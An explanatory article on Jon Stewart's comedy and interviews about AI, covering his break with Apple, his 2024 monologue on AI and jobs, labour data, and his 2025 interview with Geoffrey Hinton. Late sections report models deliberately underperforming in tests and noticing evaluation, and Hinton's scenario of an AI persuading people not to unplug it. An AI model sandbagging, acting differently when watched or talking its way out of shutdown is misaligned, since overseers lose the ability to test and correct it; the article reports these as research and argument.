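# Jon Stewart on the Dangers of AI

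## Stewart's programmes and the dispute with Apple over AI

Jon Stewart is an American comedian, best known as the host of *The Daily Show*, a satirical news programme on the cable channel Comedy Central. He succeeded Craig Kilborn and hosted the programme from 1999 to 2015. After leaving, he held press conferences in Washington on causes such as health benefits for veterans, and in 2022 he received the Kennedy Center's Mark Twain Prize for American humour. He returned to the programme on 12 February 2024, hosting only on Mondays. In *Jon Stewart returns to ‘The Daily Show’ ahead of 2024 election*, Kennedy (2024) described the return as an arrangement for that year's election cycle. But according to CP24's *Jon Stewart to stay at ‘The Daily Show’ through the 2028 election* (2026), a new contract keeps him there until December 2028.

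Stewart has regularly discussed AI since that return. He talks mostly about large language models, which are AI systems that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans. Stewart's 2024 material is mainly about jobs. The larger dangers come up later, in an October 2025 interview with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and in monologues from autumn 2026.

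### The programmes

Between his two spells at Comedy Central, Stewart made *The Problem with Jon Stewart*, a current affairs series for Apple TV+. It ran from September 2021 to October 2023 and covered subjects such as gun control and gender identity. He now hosts *The Daily Show* on Mondays and *The Weekly Show*, a podcast of long interviews, both for Comedy Central.

Stewart's first night back drew 930,000 viewers on Comedy Central, the programme's largest audience since 2018. Palmeri (2024) reported in *Jon Stewart’s return brings ‘Daily Show’ audience to highest level* that simulcasts on sister channels and a repeat brought the total to 1.85 million. These television figures are for a comeback episode, so his usual Monday audience was probably smaller.

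Each Monday episode opens with a monologue in which Stewart sits at a desk and comments on news clips arranged to make an argument. The first clip shows a promise, usually from an executive or a politician speaking in earnest, and another contradicts it, ideally from the same speaker. Stewart reacts, gets the laugh, and then says what he takes the contradiction to mean. In his monologue on AI and jobs of 1 April 2024, he did this by saying that earlier technologies had all promised "a utopian life without drudgery", but that the reality is "they come for our jobs". Berger (2024) quotes the line in *Jon Stewart rings the alarm on AI*.

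Playing two contradictory clips together is a good way to show that someone has told incompatible stories, but it can't establish which story is true. The programme chooses the clips, and the people in them have no chance to reply. A viewer who wants to know whether AI will take a particular job learns from a monologue mainly that the people selling AI have been inconsistent.

Interviews test Stewart's arguments more, because the guest can answer. On *The Daily Show*, the interview often continues the monologue's subject. The entertainment site Pajiba wrote in 2024 that his Monday episodes had more or less become his old Apple show, with one big issue at the desk followed by a long conversation with someone who knows about it. Guests have even more time to talk on his podcast, *The Weekly Show*. When Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), appeared on it in November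 2025, Stewart suggested that big chains get low prices from wholesalers simply through ordinary bargaining. Khan replied that groups of small shops sometimes pool their orders until they match a chain's volume, and still don't get the chain's price. A little later she restated one of his questions, and he called her version "a much smarter way of putting it", according to The Singju Post's transcript (2025).

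Stewart's guests can also be calmer about AI than he is. According to MIT News's summary of an episode on the future of work with the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, Autor said there was no need to shut AI down or regulate it to a standstill. But he thought AI would not be good for workers if left to itself, so "we need to steer it".

### How *The Problem* ended

The Apple show stopped abruptly in October 2023, weeks before taping of a third season was due to start. *The New York Times* broke the story. In the passage that Pixel Envy's *‘The Problem With Jon Stewart’ Is Ending* reproduces, several people with knowledge of the decision attribute the end to creative differences, and two of them mention disagreements over topics and guests. The detail about AI comes from only one person, who knew about a staff meeting and told the paper Stewart had said there that possible topics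 related to China and artificial intelligence were causing concern among Apple executives.

Other outlets published anonymous accounts that don't fully agree. *The Hollywood Reporter*'s sources said Apple told Stewart that the two sides needed to be "aligned" on topics and threatened to cancel the show, and that he then walked away rather than be "hamstrung". AppleInsider cites a source who called the parting amicable.

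China got more attention than AI at first. On 15 November 2023 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asking for a briefing by 15 December and a public promise that content critical of China's government was welcome on Apple's services. The letter, which appears in the committee's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Seek Info From Apple on Cancellation of Show* (2023), mentions AI only where it quotes the *Times*. The two lawmakers acknowledged that a company may decide what runs on its own streaming service, but they objected to a foreign government influencing the decision.

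Stewart kept quiet until February 2024, when he said on *CBS Mornings* that he had wanted somewhere to "unload thoughts" during the election season. He had expected Apple TV+ to be the place, but said the executives "didn't want me to say things that might get me in trouble". Morris (2024), in *Jon Stewart confirms Apple canceled his show*, took this to be about the election, and the quoted remarks mention neither AI nor China.

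Stewart made the claim about AI on 1 April 2024, when Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was his guest on *The Daily Show*. The FTC enforces US consumer protection law and helps enforce antitrust law, which targets monopolies and collusion. Stewart told Khan that he had wanted to interview her before, but "Apple asked us not to do it". He said the company had "literally said, please don't talk to her". He also said Apple wouldn't let his team do "even that dumb thing we just did", referring to the monologue on AI that had opened the episode.

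Morris (2024) writes in *Jon Stewart says Apple refused to let him discuss artificial intelligence* that Apple blocked Khan from the television show, but in the transcript of The Daily Show's *Lina Khan Explains the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), Stewart speaks of having her on "a podcast". The "dumb thing" was presumably a comic segment of that general kind, since Stewart gives no sign that the same script dated from his time at Apple.

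Two months later he told the story differently again. On *The Town*, a podcast about the entertainment business, he traced the break to an interview with the economist and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Stewart had argued that corporate profits were causing much of the inflation at the time. Summers asked whether that meant Apple was gouging its customers too, and Stewart said yes. The studio audience roared, and afterwards, by his account, Apple executives came down to the dressing room looking as if a factory had exploded. The clip aired after a couple of weeks of discussion. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart talks about breaking things off with Apple* quotes his conclusion that "our aims don't align in any way".

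Stewart was at first quite mild about the dispute. In AppleInsider's *Jon Stewart reveals the moment things went bad with Apple*, he says that "nobody is owed a platform", and that if a host wants shoes off at the door, a guest can take them off or go to another house. He also said explicitly that Apple had not censored him. By May 2026 he was harsher. When a listener to *The Weekly Show* asked if he had ever been fired, Stewart said Apple had made the work "untenable" and compared his time there to an "abusive relationship". The Daily Beast noted that Tim Cook was travelling to China with President Trump that same day.

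Apple has not responded to any of this, as far as the press coverage shows. It did not reply to the *Times* in October 2023, according to MacRumors' *Apple TV+ Show 'The Problem With Jon Stewart' Reportedly Canceled* (2023), or to *Fortune* after the Khan interview, and it did not comment on the account Stewart gave *The Town*. The company's reasons are therefore not publicly known. They could have included cost, ratings or the quality of the show, so its silence is not an admission.

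People other than Stewart told reporters that he and Apple disagreed over topics and guests, and that Apple wanted agreement on topics before continuing. They were anonymous, and some may well have been on his side. Stewart is the only source for the claim that AI was one of the forbidden topics, and for the request about Khan. The *Times* story does not independently confirm the AI claim, because its source was repeating what Stewart had told his staff. It does show that he was saying this in October 2023, months before he had a *Daily Show* audience to entertain, which counts in his favour. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) pointed to Apple's "vast commercial interests" in both China and AI, which would give the company a motive.

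Apple was probably nervous about AI as a subject, but it is much less certain that AI had much to do with the end of the show. In his own accounts, Stewart names the election, AI, Khan and Apple's profit margins. He gives the most detail about the quarrel over profits, and in that case Apple eventually let the clip run.

### Khan on concentrated power

Stewart raised the Apple story with Khan and asked why these companies would be "so afraid to even have these conversations out in the public sphere". She did not question his account and answered in general terms that this is a danger of leaving so much power and so many decisions to a small number of companies. She said the American founders put checks and balances on political power, and antitrust law does the same for economic power, "because you don't want an autocrat of trade" any more than a monarch. The Ticker has a clean version of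 the exchange.

Stewart worried that AI was already consolidating as other industries had. He said Apple, Microsoft and Google were buying AI start-ups (thirty in Apple's case) and competing to become the monopolist, or one of a few dominant firms. Khan said the FTC was looking into whether the big companies' investments and partnerships in AI gave them undue influence or special privileges. She also described a harm that doesn't require a merger. If competing hotels all let the same algorithm set their prices and feed it the same data, prices can rise together as if the owners had colluded.

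She proposed applying existing law, because "there's no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Regulators had left the social media companies alone in the early 2000s because the technology seemed so new, and she thought the country was still living with the results. The means of enforcing the law are modest, though. The main federal antitrust statute dates from 1890, and the FTC had about 1,200 employees and sometimes faced ten opposing lawyers for each of its own.

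At the end, Stewart asked Khan if she was optimistic about catching up "before something truly catastrophic happens through AI". Khan said no outcome was inevitable and that "we are the decision makers". Her answer was about political will. Antitrust law is less suited to preventing such a catastrophe than to dealing with price fixing. Splitting one large AI company into three would spread power but would not make any of their systems safer, and stronger competition might lead them to rush.

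When Khan returned in November 2025, by then co-chair of the transition team of New York's mayor-elect, Zohran Mamdani, she and Stewart were both gloomier. She saw "an extraordinary danger" in letting "five to seven CEOs" decide the direction of these markets, and said the Trump administration had in effect granted AI companies an amnesty. She cited scammers who clone a grandchild's voice to ask for money, and households whose electricity bills rise because of nearby data centres. Stewart said he would undo social media altogether if he could, and that AI was going to "supercharge that harm". Skydance had just bought the parent company of his own employer, Comedy Central, and he suggested that Skydance's good relations with the administration were clearing the way for it to buy Warner Bros. as well.

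Stewart's own career fits the theory poorly. Within six months of the break with Apple he was hosting a show again, and he used it to broadcast the AI segment and the interview that, by his account, Apple had refused. Skydance acquired Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026 and later that month gave Stewart, one of the president's most prominent critics on television, his longest contract extension since his return. According to CP24, viewers had wondered whether he would be next after Stephen Colbert's *Late Show* was cancelled in 2025. Khan's point still holds in a weaker form, because Stewart's advice to go to another house works only while there are other houses, and a less famous comedian would have had fewer to choose from.

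### What Stewart thinks the job is

Stewart has never claimed much independence from whoever pays for the show. Even at Comedy Central, he said on *The Town*, he can do what he wants only until the company thinks it will hurt "their beer sales". He saw the two employers as different because provocation was part of Comedy Central's brand, while television was a sideline for Apple, which sells devices.

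In August 2026, Stewart appeared on *IMO*, the podcast Michelle Obama hosts with her brother Craig Robinson, and Obama asked him whether comedy helps or hurts the political climate. "I don't know," he said. He almost wished for a double-blind study, and suggested that his programme might be "ultra-processed food" that had given the country "a kind of political diabetes". He was more certain that satire is not political power. In his view, Trump confuses "cultural power with power" and so treats a late-night joke as a threat to his office. The Daily Beast quoted these remarks in *Trump’s ‘Shocking Fragility’ Made Me Relevant Again*.

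Stewart falls back on a standard of good faith, by which any art or talk that somebody honestly puts into the world is "a win". In *Stewart Struggles To Say Daily Show Is Beneficial*, written for the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, Christy (2026) found this evasive. The criticism is fair on the narrow point, because Obama had asked about effects and Stewart answered about intentions. A sincere monologue on AI can still give its audience a wrong idea of the technology.

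## The 2024 monologue on AI and jobs

On 1 April 2024, Stewart opened *The Daily Show* with a monologue about the gap between what AI companies promise the public and what they offer employers. He said Apple had refused to let him do this kind of segment. The monologue went online as "The False Promises of AI" and had a million views in less than half a day, according to iMore's *Watch the viral AI clip Jon Stewart says Apple wouldn't let him*.

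### What Stewart played and said

Stewart began with election disinformation. His examples included a doctored picture, shared by Donald Trump, of President Biden tied up in the back of a pickup truck, and phone calls in which a fake Biden told Democrats not to vote. He said better AI would make it even harder to separate fact from fiction. He joked that, luckily, the people in charge of it had promised it would improve everything, just like the internet and social media.

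Stewart then played clips of technology executives making promises about AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "more profound than fire or electricity", and Stewart responded by obscenely heckling fire. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that with AI "addressing climate change will not be particularly difficult". Cracked's *Jon Stewart Finally Tackles A.I. After Apple Banned Him* identifies Altman as the speaker. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said AI would help scientists "cure, prevent, and manage all diseases this century".

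Stewart gave them the benefit of the doubt and asked what we are using AI for now. He answered with footage of Zuckerberg getting an AI system to make toast. Upworthy's *Jon Stewart explains why AI will never benefit the common man* quotes his response as "Toast, I can make." He suggested that the industry work on diseases and the climate while the rest of us "hold down the fort on toast".

After his line about earlier technologies coming for our jobs, Stewart asked for an assurance that AI wouldn't remove the human from the loop. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave one in a clip. But Stewart said these people sometimes "let the real truth slip out". Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, looked forward to productivity "without the tax of more people". Stewart joked that the people tax used to be called employees. When Arvind Krishna of IBM said companies could "get the same work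 done with fewer people", Stewart replied, "Not a math guy, but I think fewer means less." Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, called AI systems "fundamentally labor-replacing tools".

The rest of the monologue was about what displaced workers are supposed to do. AI's promoters say there will be work for prompt engineers, who write the instructions for AI systems. Stewart renamed the job "text question guy" and thought AI could easily take that too. He showed lawmakers who plainly did not understand the technology. TheWrap's *Jon Stewart Explains the AI ‘Bait and Switch’* describes what came next, a montage of every president from George H.W. Bush to Biden telling such workers to retrain, which Stewart called "the game."

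Without the jokes, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who sell AI promise cures, a stable climate and a life without drudgery.
2. The businesses that buy it want the same output from fewer employees, and executives sometimes admit as much.
3. Industrialisation and globalisation came with similar promises, and many workers lost their jobs and their way of life.
4. Politicians don't understand AI, and all they have to offer is retraining, which did not save people last time.

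Workers will therefore probably lose from AI, even if it eventually helps medicine or the climate. Stewart's evidence about employers consists of clips of executives, each a few seconds long, so the rest of what they said matters.

### The clips in context

The toast clip is the weakest evidence in the monologue because Stewart had asked about the present, and Zuckerberg posted the video on 20 December 2016, more than seven years before the broadcast and almost six before ChatGPT came out. It shows Jarvis, an assistant with Morgan Freeman's voice that Zuckerberg had spent a year programming for his own house. According to International Business Times UK's *Mark Zuckerberg shows his Morgan Freeman-voiced AI butler Jarvis in action*, he called the video "a fun summary" and not a live demonstration.

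The joke has also aged badly. The A.V. Club's *Jon Stewart finally got to share his AI story*, published the same week, could still say that the technology "doesn't do anything better than a human". In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). A month later the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

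These proofs don't cure diseases or help the climate, so Altman's and Zuckerberg's promises remain unfulfilled. But the proofs make it harder to dismiss those promises as only a cover for cutting staff. Stewart set scientific benefits against lost jobs, and in mathematics the two seem to be arriving together. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, mostly before either proof. About 70% said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months.

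Chesky made his remark in mid-2023 on a podcast with the investor Jason Calacanis. He estimated that AI would make Airbnb's engineers 30% more productive within a year without extra hiring. Business Insider reports that he also expected "millions of new startups" and more jobs overall, though he thought the change would be "wildly disruptive" for some people.

A 30% gain lets a company do the same work with about 23% fewer engineers, or 30% more work with the engineers it has. The choice depends largely on whether customers want more of what it makes. Stewart assumed the first outcome, and Chesky has since described something like the second. When CNBC asked whether AI had changed his hiring plans, he said "Not as much as I thought", explaining that each job needed fewer people but the business grew faster. Skift's *Airbnb’s Chesky on AI Cutting Jobs* contrasts him with other travel executives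 who cite AI as a reason to cut staff.

In April 2026, Stewart told a podcast audience about a man who had promised his investors productivity "without the tax of human labor". If he meant Chesky, as seems likely, he got both the wording and Chesky's audience wrong. Chesky's phrase "more people" refers to additional hiring, while "human labor" also covers existing employees.

Krishna told CNBC in August 2023 that countries with shrinking working-age populations needed higher productivity to maintain their quality of life, and that AI was the only answer available. *IBM CEO who plans hiring pause for 7,800 jobs due to A.I* (Confino, 2023) reports that he also expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. That October, Fortune (2023) reported his argument that more productive companies make more goods and then need more people to bring them to market. He pointed out that nobody in 1995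 foresaw five million web designers.

IBM's own plans were closer to what Stewart had in mind. Krishna had said IBM would stop hiring for 7,800 roles that AI could take over. He later clarified that, for five years, the company would not replace the 5 to 6% of staff who left such posts each year. That would remove about a quarter of the posts without layoffs. He had also written that 50 people using AI could now do human resources work that once took 700, although he said this had freed the others for more useful tasks.

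Suleyman's clip lost the most context in the editing. He was speaking at Davos in January 2024, when he still ran the start-up Inflection AI. He said that "in the long term" society would have to think hard about how to integrate these tools, because "left completely to the market" they replace labour. He expected AI to "augment us" for the next couple of decades and called its effect after that "an open question". His fuller remarks are in Daniel (2024), *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a ‘fundamentally labor replacing’ tool*. His condition about the market would have suited Stewart's argument well, but his timescale conflicted with Stewart's claim that AI was replacing viewers "not in the future, but now".

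There were better examples of AI replacing workers "now". In July 2023 Suumit Shah, who runs the Indian e-commerce company Dukaan, announced that a chatbot had let him lay off 90% of his support team, or 23 people according to The Report. In the post, which Fortune (2023) reproduces, he says the time to resolve a query fell from over two hours to about three minutes, and support costs fell by about 85%.

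The executives' full remarks still show that they valued AI partly because it saves labour. But the remarks undercut the suggestion that these men had accidentally revealed a secret plan for mass unemployment. Chesky and Krishna both predicted more jobs overall, and Suleyman was giving a warning. People who sell or use AI have good reason to make reassuring predictions, though, and the remarks don't show that those predictions were right.

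### How fast it could happen

Stewart was more alarmed two months later. On the podcast *The Town* in June 2024, he said AI would "decimate labor in a way we haven't seen". He said the Industrial Revolution had done comparable damage to blue-collar work, but AI would do it "in a week" once it came online. He suspected that the versions companies were keeping to themselves were "frighteningly capable of replacing 70% of the labor force". Berger gives no source for the figure, and it sounds like a guess. But Stewart called the outcome "not inevitable", and said the real question was how to use AI as a tool "without it becoming the factory".

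On *The Weekly Show*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor discussed how quickly AI could displace workers, in an episode that the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative (2026) dates to 22 April 2026. Autor compared long-haul truck drivers with call centre workers, estimating that the United States has about 3.5 million of each. He said that even if a perfect self-driving truck went on sale tomorrow, the old trucks would stay in use and take decades to replace. Over that time, drivers would retire and fewer young people would take up the job, a change that a labour market can absorb. Call centres have no fleet to replace, so their jobs "can go very, very quickly". Autor expected some of these jobs to survive, handling difficult calls that the AI can't resolve, and to pay better.

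This makes Stewart's "week" wrong for most of the economy but less far-fetched for work done entirely on a screen. Acemoglu described how AI could cause a catastrophe. When power looms arrived, British weavers lost about two thirds of their earnings, but they could at least become unskilled factory workers. If AI hit most occupations at once, displaced workers would have nowhere to go, which he called "Armageddon." He did not expect this soon, because companies weren't making mass layoffs and AI models could not yet do the whole of most white-collar jobs. But he did not rule it out within five years, and he thought governments should prepare.

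The economists agreed with much of the 2024 monologue. When Stewart brought up the "tax" remark, Autor said that firms want customers and would "rather not have their workers". Economists call the demand for labour a derived demand, because companies hire people only to produce something else. Autor also shared Stewart's doubts about retraining. He said that steelworkers do not become doctors in mid-life and that most adjustment happens when young people choose different careers. After the surge of Chinese imports in the 2000s, the affected places eventually recovered, but the people who had lost their jobs recovered much less.

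They corrected Stewart on other points (The Singju Post, 2026). Autor worried less that jobs would run out than that the remaining ones would need no expertise and so pay badly. He said firms have always dreamed of full automation but have been wrong about its effects. They expected numerically controlled machine tools to de-skill factory workers, but the workers became programmers instead. New occupations also appear. The United States has about 250,000 data scientists, who earn around $120,000 a year in a job that did not exist twenty years ago. But most of the new work of the past forty years has gone to highly educated people, and most American adults have no college degree.

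Stewart's idea of a "text question guy" held up fairly well in this conversation. Autor predicted that software work would split between a few highly paid specialists and a large number of people who get AI to write their apps and would be "like Uber drivers".

Stewart's biggest disagreement with Autor was about motives. According to the podcast description of the 2024 episode, iHeartPodcasts and Paramount Podcasts' *Jon Stewart On The False Promises of AI*, AI's creators are "building technology to make human workers obsolete". Autor didn't think most of them meant harm. He believed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would be interested in AI that makes workers more valuable if someone explained how to build it. Acemoglu sided with Stewart. He thinks the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do everything better than the best human experts,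 leads it towards automation. He and Autor agree that a tool could help a novice electrician, for example, do an expert's work, but Autor is more hopeful than Acemoglu, who thinks such tools will stay rare unless the whole industry changes direction.

In the 2024 monologue, Stewart had mocked retraining without proposing an alternative. Autor now proposed wage insurance. Someone who loses a $25-an-hour job and takes one at $15 would get half the difference from the government, for up to two years and up to $8,000. That would raise their pay to $20 an hour, though a full-time worker would reach the $8,000 limit in about 40 weeks. The payment goes only to people who are back in work, and they don't have to retrain first. Autor said that an earlier trial, under Obama, had paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher payroll tax revenue. He had discussed the idea with both the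 Trump administration and leading Democrats and found some enthusiasm, which makes politicians look a little less helpless than they did in Stewart's montage. Stewart said he supported the idea too.

### What has happened to jobs

Stewart got a more definite number from Tristan Harris, his guest on *The Daily Show* on 6 October 2025. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the tech industry. According to the episode summary in TheTVDB's *Tristan Harris*, AI had already cut entry-level work by 13%.

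The figure almost certainly comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), in which the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed records from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment had fallen by 13% since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. That fall is relative to less exposed workers, after accounting for company-wide shocks. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The finding is serious, but it's much narrower than a 13% fall in entry-level work, because the most exposed occupations don't include jobs such as nursing assistant.

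The gap has since grown. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the same economists found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement of workers.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but finds no discernible fall in total headcount. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI can't be the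 whole explanation. Some of the American gap may have other causes too.

On this evidence, Stewart was wrong in 2024 to say that AI was already replacing "us", if he meant workers in general, and far less than 70% of the labour force has been replaced. He was right that employers would use AI to employ fewer people in some jobs, and young workers seem to be the first affected. Layoff figures can miss this effect. If a company doesn't fill posts when people leave, as IBM planned, the people who lose out are those it would otherwise have hired, and layoff figures don't count them.

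## The 2025 interview with Geoffrey Hinton

On 9 October 2025, three days after Tristan Harris's visit to *The Daily Show*, Stewart released "AI: What Could Go Wrong?", a 98-minute episode of *The Weekly Show* in which he turned from jobs to human extinction. His guest was Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist often called the "godfather" of AI. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, recounts that Hinton did his pioneering work at the University of Toronto, joined Google in 2013 and left in 2023 to warn about the technology. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, which he told Stewart was "slightly embarrassing since I don't do physics".

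Stewart said he knew AI mostly as "a slightly more flattering search engine", and he spent about half the episode having Hinton explain how it works. Ludditus' blog post *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton* reproduces the podcast's captions.

### How a network learns to see a bird

Hinton works on neural networks, which are programs that loosely imitate brain cells. All a brain cell can do, he said, is "sometimes go ping". Whether it pings depends on votes from other cells. The strength of a connection is the number of votes, for or against, that a ping along it carries, and the brain learns mainly by changing those strengths. A concept such as "spoon" is a coalition of cells that ping together, and most of them also ping for "fork". Stewart concluded that "your brain operates on peer pressure".

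Hinton's example was a network that decides whether a picture contains a bird. For a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the network needs a million input neurons, one for the brightness of each pixel. Brightness alone is little help, because a bird can be light or dark, and the picture might show an ostrich up close or a seagull in the distance. So the next layer of neurons detects edges, where a bright patch meets a dark one.

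A neuron can detect a vertical edge by taking positive connections from a column of three pixels on the left and negative connections from three pixels on the right. Hinton gave no figures, but suppose each connection on the left has a strength of +1 and each on the right −1, a bright pixel counts as 1 and a dark one as 0, and the neuron pings if its weighted inputs add up to at least 2.

| Left column | Right column | Votes | Result |
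|---|---|---|---|
| bright | dark | 3 − 0 = 3 | ping |
| bright | bright | 3 − 3 = 0 | silence |
| dark | dark | 0 − 0 = 0 | silence |
| dark | bright | 0 − 3 = −3 | silence |

The network needs a huge number of these detectors to cover every place, angle and scale. Neurons in the next layer combine their results. Two rows of edges that meet in a point might be a beak, and a rough circle of edges might be an eye. Higher up, a neuron activates if a possible beak and a possible eye are in the right positions for a bird's head. Another combines the evidence for a head, a foot and a wing tip, and its output counts towards the answer "bird".

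Wiring all this by hand would take "like, forever", so Hinton asked Stewart to imagine a lazy builder who sets every connection to a small random number. This network outputs 50% bird and 50% not bird for any picture. The builder could strengthen one connection slightly and show the network a bird again. If the output for bird rises to 50.01%, the change is worth keeping. But a large network has about a trillion connections, and each needs many adjustments. Each trial also needs a whole batch of pictures, because a change that improves the result for one picture may worsen it for others.

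Backpropagation makes these trials unnecessary. The computer compares the network's answer with the right one and sends the error backwards through the layers, working out for every connection whether a bit more strength would make the error larger or smaller. Each strength *w* then becomes *w* − *η* × d*E*/d*w*, where *E* is the error and *η* is a small step size. The method is fast because a connection affects the answer only through the neuron it feeds, so the computer can work out that neuron's influence once and use it for all the connections leading into it. One backward pass is enough to correct all trillion connections.

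Hinton said many people had invented the method, and that his own eureka moment came in 1986. "And we were very disappointed when it didn't work," he added. He first said it needed perhaps a billion times more computing power, then lowered that to a million to avoid exaggerating. Transistors eventually shrank enough to provide the power, and the web supplied the data. With both, a network trained for a month makes its own detectors for edges and beaks, and others whose purpose is hard to make out. Engineers write the learning procedure but not what the network learns, and they can't simply read it from the network afterwards.

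### From birds to words

A large language model learns in the same way, with words instead of pixels. The network turns each word into a pattern of active neurons, and "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" produce very similar patterns because they mean similar things. Later layers combine the patterns, much as the bird network combines edges, until they activate features of the likely next word. In training, the computer takes a document that a person wrote, hides the next word and checks how much probability the model gave it. Backpropagation then adjusts the connections to raise that probability.

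"So it doesn't understand it," Stewart said. "This is merely a statistical exercise." Hinton asked him how he chose his own next word. Stewart had no idea, and said a better predictor would have saved him quite a bit of trouble. Hinton told him that people choose their next word in "pretty much the same" way.

That is a theory about people, and Stewart's failure to explain his own speech is weak evidence for it. A child also learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. Hinton soon conceded that the models are "not exactly like us", only much more like us than ordinary software is. But the lesson weakens the claim that the models "merely" predict the next word, because a network can't predict the next word of an argument well without representing something of what the argument is about.

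After this training, people rate the model's answers as good or bad, and the ratings shape its behaviour, much as an owner trains a dog. Stewart asked about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which Musk had found too "woke". Hinton said the operators control what they reward, but the shaping is "fairly superficial", and someone else can take the same model and shape it differently.

He then explained why he became worried in early 2023, which he said was "too late". A thousand copies of one network can each read a different part of the internet and work out how its connections should change. All the copies then apply the average of those changes, so each gains what the other 999 have learned. People can't share what they learn in any comparable way, so he came to think of digital networks as "just a better form of computation than us".

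### Misuse and takeover

Stewart suggested that the greatest threat came from the people who control AI, not from an AI that "becomes sentient and takes over the world". Hinton replied that there were several risks, "all pretty scary", and distinguished the misuse of AI by bad actors, which he called more urgent, from the risk of AI itself becoming the bad actor. Stewart said misuse was "most in my mind", and later that he found "sentient AI that's going to turn on humans" harder to grasp.

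Hinton's first example of misuse was corrupting the 2026 midterm elections, for which a manipulator would want detailed data on American citizens. Stewart compared the result to ultra-processed food, which manufacturers design to get past our brains. He used the same comparison against his own programme a year later. Hinton also brought up the Brexit referendum and Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained voters' Facebook data, and complained that nobody had properly investigated its effect. This was a poor example, because the UK's Information Commissioner had concluded in 2020, after a long investigation, that the firm was not involved in the referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries. When Stewart asked whether AI could help someone make new nerve agents, Hinton said that was another risk, and Stewart replied that he had hoped to hear it was not much of one.

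Stewart thought each of the technology leaders wants to be "the next emperor". He considered Musk and the investor Peter Thiel ideological, while Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman each just want to be "the guy". Hinton said there was, sadly, "quite a lot of truth" in this, but neither man offered much evidence. Stewart's best evidence was an interview in which Thiel hesitated for a long time when asked if he would prefer the human race to endure. Hinton spoke well of his former colleagues, and said Google had kept its early chatbots private because it worried about what they would say. He thought OpenAI released one first because there was so much money to be made. A year later he was less gentle. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said that Musk, Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen see themselves as supermen who ought to run society.

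Stewart doubted that Congress could regulate AI, given the industry's money and the age of some senators. "Actually, they're not so bad," Hinton said, giving Bernie Sanders as his only example. He thought the world needed strong democratic governments that cooperate, and that it was moving fast in the opposite direction.

Hinton was more hopeful about China. He had met a member of the Politburo, an engineer by training, who he thought understood the danger of an AI takeover better than American politicians do. He expected countries to compete on making AI smarter and to keep interfering in each other's elections. But he argued that no government wants an AI to seize power anywhere, so a country that learned how to build one that doesn't want to take over would gladly share the method with the others. He thought China and Europe would have to lead, since the United States wouldn't for another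 three and a half years.

The argument about shared interests is good, but one conversation with one official is weak evidence that China will act on it. A government can want safe AI everywhere and still cut corners on safety because it fears losing the race. In a later BBC interview, described in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), Hinton said countries would cooperate in the end, but asked whether they would do so in time.

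Stewart also asked how anyone would know that an AI was harmless if China announced one, since a clever enough system could just say "sure, no, I'm cool". Hinton said models already "pretend to be dumber than they are" in tests, and that one had recently asked its testers to say honestly whether they were testing it.

Hinton was probably thinking of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released ten days earlier. Anthropic's report on the model includes a test conversation in which it said "I think you're testing me" and asked for openness about what was going on. The claim about playing dumb fits an earlier experiment. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the testing company Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would make it lose the skill. Hinton was right that this had happened, but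 the testers had designed the situation to give the model a reason to do badly. Neither case shows an AI that wants power, but both make Stewart's question harder to answer, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested.

### Why not just unplug it?

Late in the interview, Stewart asked whether we should be so afraid of something when "to destroy it, we just have to unplug it". Hinton said yes, because an AI much smarter than us would also be much better at persuasion, so it could convince the person in charge of the plug that pulling it was a very bad idea. It wouldn't need a body. In an obvious reference to Trump and 6 January 2021, Hinton said that someone who wanted to "invade the capital of the US" wouldn't have to go there themselves and would "just have to be good at persuasion".

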